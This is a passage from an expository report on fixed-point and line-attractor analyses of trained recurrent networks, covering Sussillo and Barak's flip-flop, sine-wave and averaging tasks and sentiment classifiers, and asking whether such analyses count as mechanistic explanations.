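# Fixed-point and attractor analyses of recurrent networks as mechanistic explanations

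## Recurrent networks as dynamical systems, and what would count as their mechanism

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence, such as the words of a review, one step at a time and carries a list of numbers from each step to the next. An early word can affect a later output only through this list, which is called the network's state. Training adjusts the connection weights until the outputs are correct, but does not specify how the network should compute them. The result is usually a few hundred units whose individual activity is hard to interpret.

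Fixed-point analysis is one way to find out how a trained recurrent network performs its task. It treats the network as a dynamical system, a set of variables with rules for how they change over time. The analyst looks for fixed points, states at which the network would stop changing, and then studies the motion close to them, which linear equations approximate fairly well. Sussillo and Barak, in *Opening the Black Box*, applied the method to networks they had trained on small memory and signal-generation tasks, and concluded that the fixed points and the motion around them were enough to infer each network's mechanism. That conclusion is open to challenge, for their networks and for the many analysed since, because several different mechanisms might fit the same account of the fixed points, in which case the account would not identify the one that produces the behaviour.

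### States, update rules and fixed points

Write $h(t)$ for the state at step $t$, a vector with one number per unit, and $x(t)$ for the input at that step. The network is then a function $F$, its update rule:

$$h(t+1) = F(h(t), x(t))$$

A further set of weights, the readout, turns the state into an output, usually a weighted sum of the units' activations. In a network with $N$ units, each state is a point in an $N$-dimensional space, and the sequence of states on a given input is a path through that space, called a trajectory.

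A fixed point is a state $h^*$ that the update rule maps to itself when the input $x$ is held constant, so that $h^* = F(h^*, x)$. The constant input is commonly zero. Real inputs change at every step and move the state, so *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space* (2024) first finds the fixed points for a constant input, then analyses the motion near them, and finally examines how the real inputs alter that motion.

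With no input, a single unit with the rule $F(h) = \tanh(2h)$, where tanh is an S-shaped function that squashes any number into the range from −1 to 1, has three fixed points, at 0 and at about ±0.96. From a start at 0.1 the state goes to 0.20, 0.38, 0.64 and up towards 0.96, and from −0.1 it mirrors that path down towards −0.96. The outer two fixed points are stable, because nearby states return to them, and the middle one is unstable. The unit can therefore store one bit, and an input pulse flips the bit if the pulse is large enough to carry the state across 0.

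A stable fixed point is the simplest kind of attractor. *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain* (Khona and Fiete, 2021) defines an attractor as the minimal set of states to which all nearby states eventually flow, and the set can be a single point, a line, a ring or something more complicated. In a network with more than one unit, a fixed point can also be a saddle, which is stable in some directions and unstable in others. A saddle with one unstable direction can separate the states that flow to one attractor from those that flow to another, much as 0 does for the single unit. In a large network nobody can solve for these points by hand, so analysts search for them numerically.

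### Modes, selection vectors and line attractors

Close to a fixed point, and for small inputs around zero, a first-order approximation can stand in for the update rule:

$$h(t+1) - h^* \approx J_{\text{rec}}\,(h(t) - h^*) + J_{\text{inp}}\,x(t)$$

The two matrices are Jacobians, tables of first derivatives. Each entry of the recurrent Jacobian $J_{\text{rec}}$ gives how much one unit's next value changes per small change in the current value of that unit or another, and $J_{\text{inp}}$ does the same for changes in the input. For the tanh unit, the recurrent Jacobian is a single number. It is 2 at the middle fixed point, so a small displacement from that point doubles at each step, and about 0.17 at the outer fixed points, where a small displacement shrinks to about a sixth of its size at each step.

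With many units, the same analysis applies to each mode separately. A right eigenvector $r$ of the Jacobian is a pattern of activity that the Jacobian multiplies by its eigenvalue $\lambda$. The pattern decays if $\lambda$ is smaller than 1 in magnitude and grows if it is larger; complex eigenvalues, which come in pairs, add rotation. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues convert each eigenvalue into a time constant, $\tau = |1/\ln|\lambda||$, which measures memory in steps (*Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, 2019). An eigenvalue of 0.5 gives 1.4 steps and one of 0.99 gives about a hundred.

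Each mode also has a left eigenvector $\ell$. Its dot product with a displacement gives the amount of that mode which the displacement contains. Putting the pieces together, the effect of one input $x$ that is still present $k$ steps after it first changes the state is

$$\sum_a \lambda_a^k \; r_a \,(\ell_a \cdot J_{\text{inp}}\,x)$$

This reads most easily from the right. The input changes the state by $J_{\text{inp}}x$, the left eigenvector measures how much of that change belongs to mode $a$, the eigenvalue shrinks or preserves the amount over $k$ steps, and the right eigenvector gives the direction in which the remainder shows up. For the slowest mode the left eigenvector decides what the network will still hold much later, and it goes here by the name of selection vector. (*Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics* calls it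 the "input mode" and the matching right eigenvector the "output mode".)

Two units are enough to show why the left and right eigenvectors need separate names. Let the first unit's next value be its present value plus half of the second unit's, and let the second unit simply halve:

$$J_{\text{rec}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Any state with the second unit at zero stays where it is, so the points $(a, 0)$ form a line of fixed points. Displacements off the line halve at each step. This is a line attractor, and it can hold a graded quantity, whereas the tanh unit can hold only one bit. The slow mode has eigenvalue 1. Its right eigenvector, $(1, 0)$, points along the line, and its left eigenvector, the selection vector, is $(1, 1)$. A pulse of $(0, 1)$ takes the state through $(0.5, 0.5)$ and $(0.75, 0.25)$ towards $(1, 0)$. The line ends up holding the full pulse,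 although the pulse did not change the first unit when it arrived. A pulse of $(1, -1)$ changes the first unit at once but then decays to zero, because its dot product with the selection vector is zero. In both cases, the first unit's initial response differs from the value the line ends up holding.

A line attractor needs precise tuning. For nearly linear neurons, Khona and Fiete describe this tuning as feedback that exactly cancels the decay of activity, and a trained network is unlikely to achieve an exact match. If the eigenvalue is 0.99 instead of 1, the only true fixed point is zero, but a stored value still keeps 90 per cent of its size over ten steps, which is enough for a ten-step task. Such states are called slow points. Sussillo and Barak argue for including them in the analysis because few realistic tasks need infinite memory, so training does not push networks towards it.

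*Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (2021) justifies linearising with the Hartman-Grobman theorem, by which a nonlinear system behaves qualitatively like its linearisation near a hyperbolic fixed point. In a discrete-time system, a fixed point is hyperbolic if no eigenvalue has magnitude exactly 1. A line attractor has an eigenvalue of 1 by definition, so the theorem does not cover one of the main objects the method is used to find. An eigenvalue of 0.999 satisfies the condition, but the theorem may then apply only in a very small neighbourhood. Sussillo and Barak use a more practical criterion, which is that the linear term must outweigh both the remaining motion at the chosen point and the quadratic term. One can check this numerically for the displacements the network actually makes.

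### One trajectory, two networks

A plot of the states a network visits describes its trajectories. The update rule also determines what would happen from states the network never reaches. Two one-unit networks show how much such a plot can leave out.

Network A keeps its state and adds the input, so $h(t+1) = h(t) + x(t)$, and it receives the inputs 1, 1, 1. Network B halves its state before adding the input, so $h(t+1) = 0.5\,h(t) + x(t)$, and it receives 1, 1.5, 2. Both go through the states 0, 1, 2, 3, so plots of their states are identical. If each state is raised by 1 after the first step and the inputs stay the same, both networks continue from 2, but A then goes to 3 and 4 while B goes to 2.5 and 3.25.

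| Step | A | A, pushed | B | B, pushed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3.25 |

The difference stays at 1 in A but shrinks to 0.5 and then to 0.25 in B. A is an accumulator, and B is a leaky unit whose rising inputs happen to offset the leak.

For an artificial network, the push is convenient but unnecessary, because whoever trained the network has the weights, and therefore $F$, as well as the inputs. With the input at zero, every state of A is a fixed point with eigenvalue 1, while B's only fixed point is 0, with eigenvalue 0.5. This is enough to tell A and B apart. Fixed-point analysis adds to a picture of trajectories because it works from the rule $F$ itself.

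A brain recording provides much less information. Versteeg, McCart and colleagues (2026) explain in *Computation-through-Dynamics Toolkit* that the dynamical rules are not directly observable and the external inputs usually aren't either, so a model fitted to the recording has to infer both from the same activity. A unit with no memory, which just copies its input, also goes 0, 1, 2, 3 if the inputs are 1, 2, 3. Similarly, a fitted model can reproduce the activity entirely through its inferred inputs, without having learned any of the circuit's own dynamics. Versteeg and colleagues call this failure dynamical misattribution. Khona and Fiete raise a related problem. When the inputs and the behaviour are themselves low-dimensional, low-dimensional activity reveals little about the circuit, since the inputs alone could have confined the activity to a few dimensions.

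Knowing the inputs would distinguish A from B, but not every such pair of networks. Suppose a third network adds its inputs as A does, but returns to 0 whenever the total exceeds 3. On inputs 1, 1, 1, it goes through the same states as A: 0, 1, 2, 3. The two networks differ only when the total passes 3. Adding 1 to the state after the first step makes this happen, and the third network then goes through 2, 3, 0 instead of 2, 3, 4. Observing a network during a task shows how its update rule behaves only on the trajectories that the task produces.

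### Mechanisms and descriptions

The word "mechanism" has a reasonably settled minimal sense in the philosophy of science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) defines a mechanism as parts whose activities and interactions are organised so that they are responsible for a phenomenon. In a recurrent network, the obvious candidates for the parts are the units. Their activities are the sums and squashing functions they compute, and the weights supply the organisation. The entry excludes correlations and mere temporal sequences, among other things.

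Philosophers use the term "phenomenal model" for the opposite extreme from a mechanistic model, because it describes only the phenomenon. By the definition the encyclopedia takes from Craver and Kaplan, a phenomenal model describes a mechanism's inputs, its outputs and the factors that modulate it, but omits the relevant causal structure inside. For example, a lookup table from reviews to "positive" or "negative" could be perfectly accurate, but it would explain nothing about how a network classifies reviews.

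A fixed-point account falls between the two. Unlike a lookup table, it supports predictions about untried interventions, as in the table above. But it describes the network in terms of modes, and a mode is a pattern spread over many units rather than a separable part. Versteeg and colleagues place dynamics at the level of the algorithm, below the task that a circuit performs and above the neurons that implement it. Philosophers disagree about whether an account at that level can be a mechanistic explanation.

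### Four questions to put to each case

No general argument will decide the issue for all networks at once, since the evidence differs so much from one study to the next. The cases can at least face the same questions. These four are this report's own yardstick and not an established standard in the field:

1. Does the reduced description reproduce the behaviour?
2. What does it leave out?
3. Do perturbations bear it out?
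4. Would a different mechanism fit the same evidence?

Reproducing the network's behaviour is a minimal requirement for an account of its mechanism, but an account can fail it. One can test this by running the reduced system (a linear approximation, say, or a single mode) in place of the full network and comparing the results. Success shows that the description is sufficient for the inputs tried. Reproducing the data is weaker evidence of mechanism when a model is fitted to recordings. Versteeg and colleagues cite work in which models reconstructed neural activity near-perfectly but had the wrong dynamics, and work in which models with invented features, such as extra dimensions that the true system lacked, often reconstructed the data better than models without them.

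Every reduction leaves something out, and whether the omission matters depends on what one wants to explain. In the two-unit network above, an analyst who keeps only the slow mode would predict that a pulse of $(0, 1)$ puts the first unit at 1 immediately. The real values are 0, 0.5, 0.75 and so on. The prediction is twice the real value on the step after the pulse, but the error is negligible twenty steps later. Analyses of this kind often leave out the faster modes, states far from any fixed point, and the effects of inputs too large for the linear approximation.

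Perturbation means a deliberate change to the state, the units or the weights. One of the clearest biological examples comes from the neurons that hold the eyes in position, which neuroscientists have long modelled as a line attractor. A brief command to move the eyes shifts these neurons' activity to a new level, which persists even in the dark. Khona and Fiete report that single neurons in this circuit do not sustain their activity after an injected current, and that the stored eye position decays faster when drugs block synapses and so weaken the feedback between neurons. In the terms used above, the drugs turned something like A into something like B, as one would expect if feedback within the network holds the value.

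Khona and Fiete point out that the return of a network's state to a line or plane after a perturbation does not establish an attractor, because a feedforward pathway that projects onto only a few dimensions would erase the perturbation just as quickly. They consider the evidence decisive when the same set of states persists across a wide range of conditions, including sleep and the removal of inputs that could have imposed those states.

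A rival mechanism is the hardest of the four possibilities to exclude, and it can arise in two ways. The first is that different dynamics can produce the same trajectory, as with A and B. This problem also arises outside toy examples. In *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models*, Tolle, Balsells-Rodas and colleagues (2026) consider three competing models of how a brain circuit reaches a decision, one with a point attractor, one with a line attractor and one with two stable states, and note that all three can generate trajectories that an observer could not tell apart. In such cases, fixed-point analysis of the true update rule would identify the mechanism, but that rule is hard to obtain.

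Different weights can also produce the same dynamics, in which case even a perfect fixed-point analysis gives the same result for both networks. Khona and Fiete remark that positive feedback need not be excitatory, since two neurons that inhibit each other's inhibition also sustain activity. So two units that excite each other can store a value in their sum, two units that inhibit each other can store it in their difference, and both pairs can have a line attractor with identical eigenvalues. Telling the pairs apart requires perturbing the units themselves, because raising both units' activity by the same amount changes a stored sum but not a stored difference. Variation in the weights appears to be normal in trained networks. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) reports that weights differ widely between networks trained on the same task, while the layout of their fixed points stays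 the same.

Identical outputs are weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than identical trajectories. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) construct a recurrent network of four noisy units and a feedforward chain that have the same output probabilities for every input at the delay when the networks respond. No number of input-output trials at that delay can tell the two apart, but recording from one interior unit does so at odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials. They also trained 30 recurrent networks to report whether a string of binary digits contains an odd or even number of ones, and all 30 reached 100 per cent accuracy. They then replaced the activity of chosen units with the values a different string would have produced, and looked for the smallest set of units that made the output follow the other string at least nine times in ten. Ten networks needed two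 units, nineteen needed three and one needed four. These counts do not show whether the 30 networks share their dynamics, but they do show that the parts of a network's mechanism cannot be inferred from its behaviour alone.

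## A memory network with eight stable states

Most later work on the fixed points of trained networks builds on *Opening the Black Box* (Sussillo and Barak, 2013). The paper introduced a way to find fixed points that simulation misses and applied it to three trained networks. One of these, which stores three bits, remains the standard demonstration of the method.

### Searching for states that barely move

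Sussillo and Barak treat time as continuous. They write $x$ for the state ($h$ in the previous section) and $F(x)$ for its rate of change, not the next state. A fixed point is therefore a state where $F(x) = 0$, and a mode decays if its eigenvalue has a negative real part.

Running a network forwards until it settles finds its stable fixed points. Running it backwards finds repellers, which are unstable in every direction. Neither finds saddles, because a saddle has some directions that lead away from it in forward time and others that lead away in backward time. Sussillo and Barak therefore search by minimising a function:

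$$q(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,|F(x)|^2$$

The function $q$ is half the squared speed, so it is zero at fixed points and positive everywhere else. An optimiser starts from some state and adjusts it to reduce $q$ until $q$ stops falling. It does not follow the path the network itself would take. Close to a fixed point, the velocity is roughly $J\,\delta x$, where $\delta x$ is the displacement from the fixed point and $J$ is the Jacobian of $F$, so $q$ is roughly $\tfrac{1}{2}|J\,\delta x|^2$. Unless $J$ has a zero eigenvalue, $q$ therefore has an isolated local minimum at the fixed point, whatever the signs of the eigenvalues, and the optimiser can reach saddles as well as attractors.

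Their first example has two variables:

$$\dot{x}_1 = (1 - x_1^2)\,x_2, \qquad \dot{x}_2 = x_1/2 - x_2$$

The system has attractors at $(1, \tfrac{1}{2})$ and $(-1, -\tfrac{1}{2})$, and a saddle at the origin, where the eigenvalues are about 0.37 and −1.37. From the state $(0.1, 0)$, the system moves away from the origin and converges to $(1, \tfrac{1}{2})$. Minimising $q$ from the same state leads to the origin instead. Only states exactly on one curve through the saddle flow into it, so a simulation would practically never end there.

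The function $q$ can also have a minimum where the speed is not zero. Its gradient is $J^{\mathsf T}F$, which vanishes at a fixed point but also wherever no small displacement changes the speed to first order. Sussillo and Barak illustrate this with a second system:

$$\dot{x}_1 = x_2 - (x_1^2 + \tfrac{1}{4} + a), \qquad \dot{x}_2 = x_1 - x_2$$

For negative $a$ it has two fixed points, which merge at $a = 0$ and then disappear. At $a = 0.3$ it has none, but $q$ has a local minimum at $(0.5, 0.65)$, where the speed is about 0.21. Sussillo and Barak call this slow point the "ghost" of a fixed point. Trajectories converge on a common path past it and slow down as they pass. The eigenvalues there are 0 and −2 (the article prints −√2), so displacements across the path decay while the state drifts along it.

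Whether linearisation is any use at such a point depends on the two conditions mentioned in the previous section, which Sussillo and Barak write as inequalities:

$$|J\,\delta x| > |F(x^*)|, \qquad |J\,\delta x| > \left|\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta x\, F''(x^*)\,\delta x\right|$$

The leftover velocity at the chosen point $x^*$ sets a minimum size for the displacement, and the quadratic term sets a maximum. At a true fixed point the minimum is zero. At the slow point just described, displacements straight across the path satisfy both conditions if their length is between about 0.11 and 4. Displacements along the path satisfy neither, because the linear term is zero in that direction and only the leftover velocity and the quadratic term remain. A small $q$ means the leftover velocity is small but has no bearing on the quadratic term, so an analyst has to check that term separately.

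### Eight memories and the saddles between them

The flip-flop task has three inputs and three outputs. Each input is zero most of the time and occasionally sends a brief pulse of +1 or −1. Each output has to hold the sign of the latest pulse on its own input, regardless of pulses on the other two. The network must therefore be able to store $2^3 = 8$ different memories.

Sussillo and Barak used 1,000 tanh units with random recurrent weights and fed the three outputs back into the network. They trained it with FORCE, a rule published by Sussillo and Abbott in 2009. Training adjusted only the three sets of readout weights, but because of the feedback, this also changed the effective connections among the units by a matrix of rank 3. The training procedure did not specify eight attractors or saddles between them.

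To find the fixed points, they drove the network through all the transitions between memories, randomly picked 600 of the states it visited, and minimised $q$ from each with the input set to zero. This gave 26 distinct fixed points. Eight are stable, one for each memory. Sixteen are saddles with one unstable direction, and the other two have four unstable directions each.

The saddles with one unstable direction appear to connect the memories. When Sussillo and Barak started the network just off such a saddle, along its unstable direction, the state moved to a memory. Some pairs of memories have more than one saddle between them, which does not happen in networks designed to store eight patterns. Trajectories from the two points with four unstable directions seem to link three memories, and Sussillo and Barak saw no obvious use for them.

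Sussillo and Barak then tested whether the network uses a saddle when it flips a bit. For the transition from memory (−1, −1, −1) to (1, −1, −1), they raised the size of the input pulse from 0 to 1 in small steps. As the pulse grew, the trajectories came closer to the saddle, and then the state switched to the new memory. They take this to illustrate the saddle's "mechanistic role" in the transition.

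The result does show that the saddle lies on the boundary this pulse has to cross. A pulse that is too weak leaves the state in the old memory's basin of attraction, the set of states that flow to that memory, and a strong enough pulse moves it into the new memory's basin. A pulse of some intermediate size leaves the state on the boundary. From there it can reach neither memory, and in this network it moves toward the saddle. Pulses near that size produce trajectories that pass close to the saddle.

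The test is weaker evidence about normal operation. A pulse of size 1 carries the state well over the boundary, so the ordinary transition need not pass near the saddle. The experiment also covers only one of the 24 one-bit transitions and pushes the state in only one direction. Most importantly, it leaves the saddle in place. To show that the transition depends on the saddle, one would have to change the weights to move or remove it, then check whether the pulse size needed to flip the bit changes as predicted.

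The whole boundary determines the outcome of a pulse, but a linearisation at the saddle gives the boundary's orientation only near that point. Dabholkar and Barak (2025), in *Finding separatrices of dynamical flows with Deep Koopman Eigenfunctions*, aim to compute the boundary itself. They train a neural network to represent a function $\psi$ that grows exponentially, at a fixed rate, along every trajectory of the system under study. The function is zero on the boundary, where states never reach an attractor. For the one-variable system $\dot{x} = x - x^3$, which has attractors at ±1, the function is $x/\sqrt{|1-x^2|}$, and its zero is at the unstable point, $x = 0$.

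Dabholkar and Barak checked the method on a 64-unit network that stores one bit. They drew random curves from one memory to the other, ran the network from 100 points on each curve to see where the outcome switched, and found that the zeros of $\psi$ agreed closely with the switches. They also used $\psi$ to look for the smallest push that flips the bit, and found one shorter than the push needed straight towards the other memory. The line between two attractors is therefore a poor guide to what will flip a bit. They acknowledge that a good approximation of $\psi$ may still misplace the boundary. The method also works where there is no saddle. One of their test systems has two stable oscillations with an unstable one between them and no fixed points, so minimising $q$ would not reveal the boundary.

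### A sine wave generated far from any fixed point

Sussillo and Barak chose their next task because, unlike a flip-flop, it does not keep the network at or near fixed points most of the time. They trained a 200-unit network to produce a sine wave at one of 51 frequencies, between 0.1 and 0.6 radians per second, with a constant input that specified the frequency. This time training changed all the weights.

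A constant input changes the velocity at every state, so each of the 51 inputs gives the network a different set of fixed points. Sussillo and Barak therefore kept the relevant input on during each search. For each frequency, they found a fixed point in the middle of the loop the state follows, and this point exists only while the input is on. It has two unstable directions, with a complex pair of eigenvalues $\alpha \pm i\omega$. Close to the point, the state spirals outwards at $\omega$ radians per second.

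The network stays well away from these points, and a frequency calculated at the centre of a loop may not hold on the loop itself. Yet $\omega$ closely matched the target frequency for all 51 inputs. Sussillo and Barak also checked the quadratic condition and found that the linear term was at least twice the size of the quadratic term on every trajectory.

The linearisation explains the wave's frequency but not its amplitude. With $\alpha$ positive, a linear system would spiral outwards for ever, whereas the network settles into a wave of height 1. The nonlinear terms, which the linearisation omits, must stop the growth.

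### Two numbers on a plane of slow points

In the third task, the network receives a pulse with a random value between −1 and 1 every 5 to 30 seconds and has to output the average of the last two values, so it must store two continuous quantities. A designer would probably use a plane attractor, the two-dimensional version of a line attractor, with one direction for each stored value.

Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 100 units on this task and found something close to that. The states with $q$ below $10^{-4}$ form a two-dimensional surface, and at each of them two modes have eigenvalues near zero while the other 98 decay fast. Almost none of the points on the surface are true fixed points. They found two with $q$ around $10^{-21}$ and treat them as fixed, but concede that these too might be ghosts. When they ran the network for 1,000 seconds, the state drifted slowly across the surface,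 and the two points organised the pattern of drift. A trial lasts about 30 seconds, which is too short for the drift to matter.

In this case, Sussillo and Barak tested whether the reduced description reproduces the behaviour. They replaced the network with a series of linear systems, so that at each moment the state moved according to the linearisation at the nearest of 2,000 slow points. They then compared the two stored values with those in the full network 20 seconds after a pulse. The mean squared error was 0.0067 for the new value and 0.074 for the older one, which has to move from the "latest" direction to the "previous" one. These correspond to typical errors of about 0.08 and 0.27 on a scale from −1 to 1. The linear systems therefore store a new value fairly well but transfer the old one rather roughly. For comparison, the trained network's mean squared error on the task was around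 $10^{-7}$.

The comparison also begins only after the pulse, because the input was too strong for the linear approximation. Sussillo and Barak used the full network for the one second that the input was on. The comparison therefore tests whether the linear systems reproduce how the state settles after a pulse, but not how the pulse moves it.

They also added random noise to the recurrent weights. At a standard deviation of 0.006, the surface stayed in roughly the same place, but $q$ rose all over it and the output began to drift, as expected if the output depends on slow motion along the surface. The test was not selective, though, because the noise altered every connection at once and could have disrupted the task in other ways.

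### What the search can miss

The optimiser finds a minimum near its starting state, and nothing in the procedure shows that the resulting list is complete. For the flip-flop, one can show that it isn't. The velocity in that network is $-x$ plus a bounded term, so all states far from zero move inwards. For a system like this, the Poincaré–Hopf theorem constrains the fixed points. Count +1 for each one with an even number of unstable directions and −1 for each one with an odd number. The total must be 1, provided no eigenvalue is exactly zero. The tanh unit of the previous section, with two stable points and an unstable one between them, gives 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. Three such units side by side would make the simplest possible 3-bit memory, with 27 fixed points:

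| Unstable directions | Three separate units | Trained network, as found |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 12 | 16 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Number of points | 27 | 26 |
| Signed total | 1 | −6 |

The 26 points sum to −6, so the search must have missed at least seven points with an even number of unstable directions. Some of these may resemble the six points with two unstable directions in the simple memory, and they would matter if pulses arrived on two inputs at once. The missing points don't undermine the account of one-bit transitions, because the saddles it relies on are on the list, but the well-known picture of this network shows only some of its fixed points. The theorem also implies that the number of fixed points is odd. Sussillo and Barak report exactly two for the four slowest sine waves, so there must be at least one more.

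Later studies differ greatly in how widely they search. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) minimises $q$ from 10,000 states that the network visited. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) uses six starting states for each of two rhythms, one at the average activity and five very close to it. *The Distribution of Unstable Fixed Points in Chaotic Neural Networks* (2022) searches until new points become rare, then extrapolates to estimate how many exist.

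An exact method can find fixed points in networks of rectified linear units, which output zero for negative input and pass positive input through unchanged. The state space of such a network divides into regions. Within each region the update rule is linear, so a fixed point is the solution of a linear equation. Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues, in *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training*, pick a region at random, solve its equation, and check whether the solution lies in that region. If it doesn't, they move to the region that contains the solution and try again. The same procedure finds cycles, in which the state repeats after several steps. A network could store a memory in a cycle, which a search for minima of $q$ is not designed to find.

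Checking every region is usually infeasible, since 100 such units give $2^{100}$ regions. *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* (2024) proves that far fewer need to be checked if the recurrent weight matrix has low rank. With rank 2 and 100 units, the number is at most 5,051, which is small enough for an exhaustive search. In one of the paper's networks, the exhaustive search found 17 fixed points, and an approximate search with the same amount of computation generally missed some of them.

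Software has made the original search a routine step. The best-known package is probably *FixedPointFinder*, which Golub and Sussillo (2018) released for general use. The user supplies the starting states and the constant inputs, so the results still depend on both. Other tools add filters. By default, mrnntorch's *elman_fp_finder* merges points within a tolerance of 0.001 and discards those far from the rest, and BrainPy's *SlowPointFinder* offers similar options. The number of fixed points a paper reports therefore depends partly on settings like these.

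The input has to stay constant during the search. This suits the flip-flop, whose input is zero between pulses, but a network that processes sentences may never be in the zero-input condition that its zero-input fixed points describe. Sussillo and Barak list inputs that vary over time as a possible extension of the method. Noise causes a similar difficulty, because it can shift the points at which the average motion stops. *Paradoxical noise preference in RNNs* (2026) deals with this by running separate searches with and without the effect of noise.

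### Four questions about the flip-flop

The reduced description reproduces the network's storage of memories, because a state near one of the eight stable points stays there while the input is zero, and holding a memory requires nothing more. Nobody has shown that it also reproduces the transitions between memories. Sussillo and Barak replaced the moving-average network with its linearisations but did not do the same for the flip-flop network, and they did not use the saddles to predict how large a pulse must be to flip a bit.

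The fixed-point account mainly leaves out the effect of the pulses. Six possible pulses and eight memories make 48 combinations. In half of them the pulse should flip only the bit it targets, and in the other half it should change nothing. Whether this happens depends on where each pulse leaves the state relative to the boundaries between basins, which a search for fixed points at zero input does not reveal. The account also doesn't show which units or connections hold each bit.

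Perturbations support this explanation for one saddle, with the reservations above. Dabholkar and Barak also pushed network states across boundaries, and their results support the same general picture, but in other, much smaller networks.

A different dynamical mechanism is unlikely to fit the same evidence. Sussillo and Barak had the network's equations, so they could identify its eight stable states directly rather than infer them from its activity. The network's outputs alone would not have established these states, since some trained networks perform the flip-flop task without any stable fixed points.

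The arrangement of fixed points cannot show how a network's parts maintain its stable states, because networks with very different parts can have much the same arrangement. Golub and Sussillo distribute their software with a 3-bit flip-flop of 16 LSTM units, which have internal gates that the thousand tanh units of the larger network lack. It too has eight stable fixed points, with saddles between them. In the larger network, the feedback from the three outputs is an obvious place to look for the mechanism, because training affected the recurrent dynamics only through that feedback. Cutting the feedback from one output would show whether the network loses only that bit or all three. Sussillo and Barak do not report such an experiment.

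## The line attractor in sentiment classifiers

Unlike the flip-flop task, most practical tasks don't determine in advance what a network has to store. A network that classifies reviews as positive or negative might keep track of topics, grammar or the last few words, and the training procedure does not specify which. Maheswaranathan and colleagues applied Sussillo and Barak's search to networks trained on this task and concluded that the networks use a much simpler mechanism, in which each word moves the state a little way along a line attractor and the position at the end of the review gives the answer.

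They trained four architectures. A vanilla network passes a weighted sum of its previous state and the current word through tanh. The other three (the LSTM, the gated recurrent unit or GRU, and the update gate network or UGRNN) also have gates, which control how much of its old value each unit keeps. The training data were 50,000 film reviews from IMDB, 500,000 user reviews from Yelp, and 11,855 sentences from film reviews in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. For each of the twelve combinations of architecture and dataset, they analysed the network that did best on validation data. Their main example is an LSTM trained on Yelp.

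Single units in this LSTM are hard to interpret, but two or three directions in the state space account for about 90 per cent of the variance. In an untrained LSTM, the same reviews produce states that spread over many more directions. The trained network's state starts near the centre. Words such as "amazing" move it towards one end, words such as "horrible" move it towards the other, and neutral words hardly move it.

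Khona and Fiete's warning about low-dimensional activity applies here, since the behaviour is a single yes-or-no answer and some low-dimensional separation is to be expected. Maheswaranathan and colleagues therefore derived four predictions from the line-attractor hypothesis:

1. The slow points lie roughly on a line, and the line is aligned with the readout weights.
2. Without input, the state quickly reaches the nearest slow point and then stays there.
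3. Near each slow point, positive and negative words have separable effects on the state.
4. The network adds up these effects along the line.

### A curve of slow points

They ran the network with its input set to zero, starting from states it had visited while processing text. The change in state per step, relative to the state's size, approached zero within a few steps and was often small from the start.

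They then searched for slow points by minimising $q$, defined here as the average squared change per unit in one step, and kept about 500 points per network with $q$ below $10^{-8}$. At that threshold, a typical unit changes by $10^{-4}$ per word. Over an average Yelp review of about 175 words, it would move by less than 0.02 even if it drifted in one direction throughout, which is small relative to a GRU unit's range of −1 to 1. For reviews of this length, it hardly matters whether the points are truly fixed.

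The points lie along a curve whose main axis is aligned with the readout weights, so moving along the curve changes the output. A second method, which works in the full state space instead of a projection, also arranged the points in one dimension. The eigenvalues are also consistent with a line attractor, since at each point nearly all modes decay and only a few have eigenvalues with magnitude close to 1.

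All of this describes the network with zero input, which it never receives when processing text. Maheswaranathan and colleagues repeated the linearisation with the average word as the input and got the same results, but this was a weak test because the average word vector is very close to zero.

### What one word leaves behind

The first section stated the formula for the effect of a single input. Its derivation shows what the line-attractor account commits one to. Let $\Delta h_t$ be the displacement from a slow point after $t$ words. Near that point,

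$$\Delta h_t = J_{\text{rec}}\,\Delta h_{t-1} + J_{\text{inp}}\,x_t$$

If the network starts at the slow point, the displacement after two words is $J_{\text{rec}}J_{\text{inp}}x_1 + J_{\text{inp}}x_2$. After $T$ words it is

$$\Delta h_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} J_{\text{rec}}^{\,T-t}\, J_{\text{inp}}\,x_t$$

Each word contributes one term, and no term depends on any other word.

To compute the powers of the Jacobian, write $J_{\text{rec}} = R\Lambda L$. The columns of $R$ are the right eigenvectors, the rows of $L = R^{-1}$ are the left eigenvectors, and $\Lambda$ has the eigenvalues on its diagonal. Since $LR$ is the identity, $J_{\text{rec}}^2 = R\Lambda L R\Lambda L = R\Lambda^2 L$, and likewise $J_{\text{rec}}^k = R\Lambda^k L$. A word $x$ that comes $k$ steps before the end therefore contributes

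$$R\Lambda^k L\, J_{\text{inp}}\,x = \sum_a \lambda_a^k \; r_a\,(\ell_a \cdot J_{\text{inp}}\,x)$$

A word such as "delicious" changes the activity of many units at once, but most of this change soon disappears. The projection of the change onto the selection vector gives the amount that will last. The network stores that amount along the matching right eigenvector, which in a line attractor points along the line.

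Suppose now that the slowest eigenvalue is exactly 1 and that one can neglect all the other modes. With readout weights $w$, the final output is then a constant plus

$$\sum_{t} (w \cdot r_1)(\ell_1 \cdot J_{\text{inp}}\,x_t)$$

This gives every word a score and adds up the scores, regardless of word order. A bag-of-words classifier, a much simpler model, does the same by counting each word in a text, multiplying each count by a learned weight and summing the results. Taken literally, the account therefore implies that the recurrent network is equivalent to a bag-of-words classifier whose weights one can calculate from the Jacobians. The equivalence is only approximate, because the Jacobians vary along the line and so a word's score may too.

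### How long the modes last

The time constant $\tau = |1/\ln|\lambda||$ comes from setting a mode's decay over $t$ steps, $\lambda^t$, equal to $e^{-t/\tau}$. The following values show what it means for a 175-word review:

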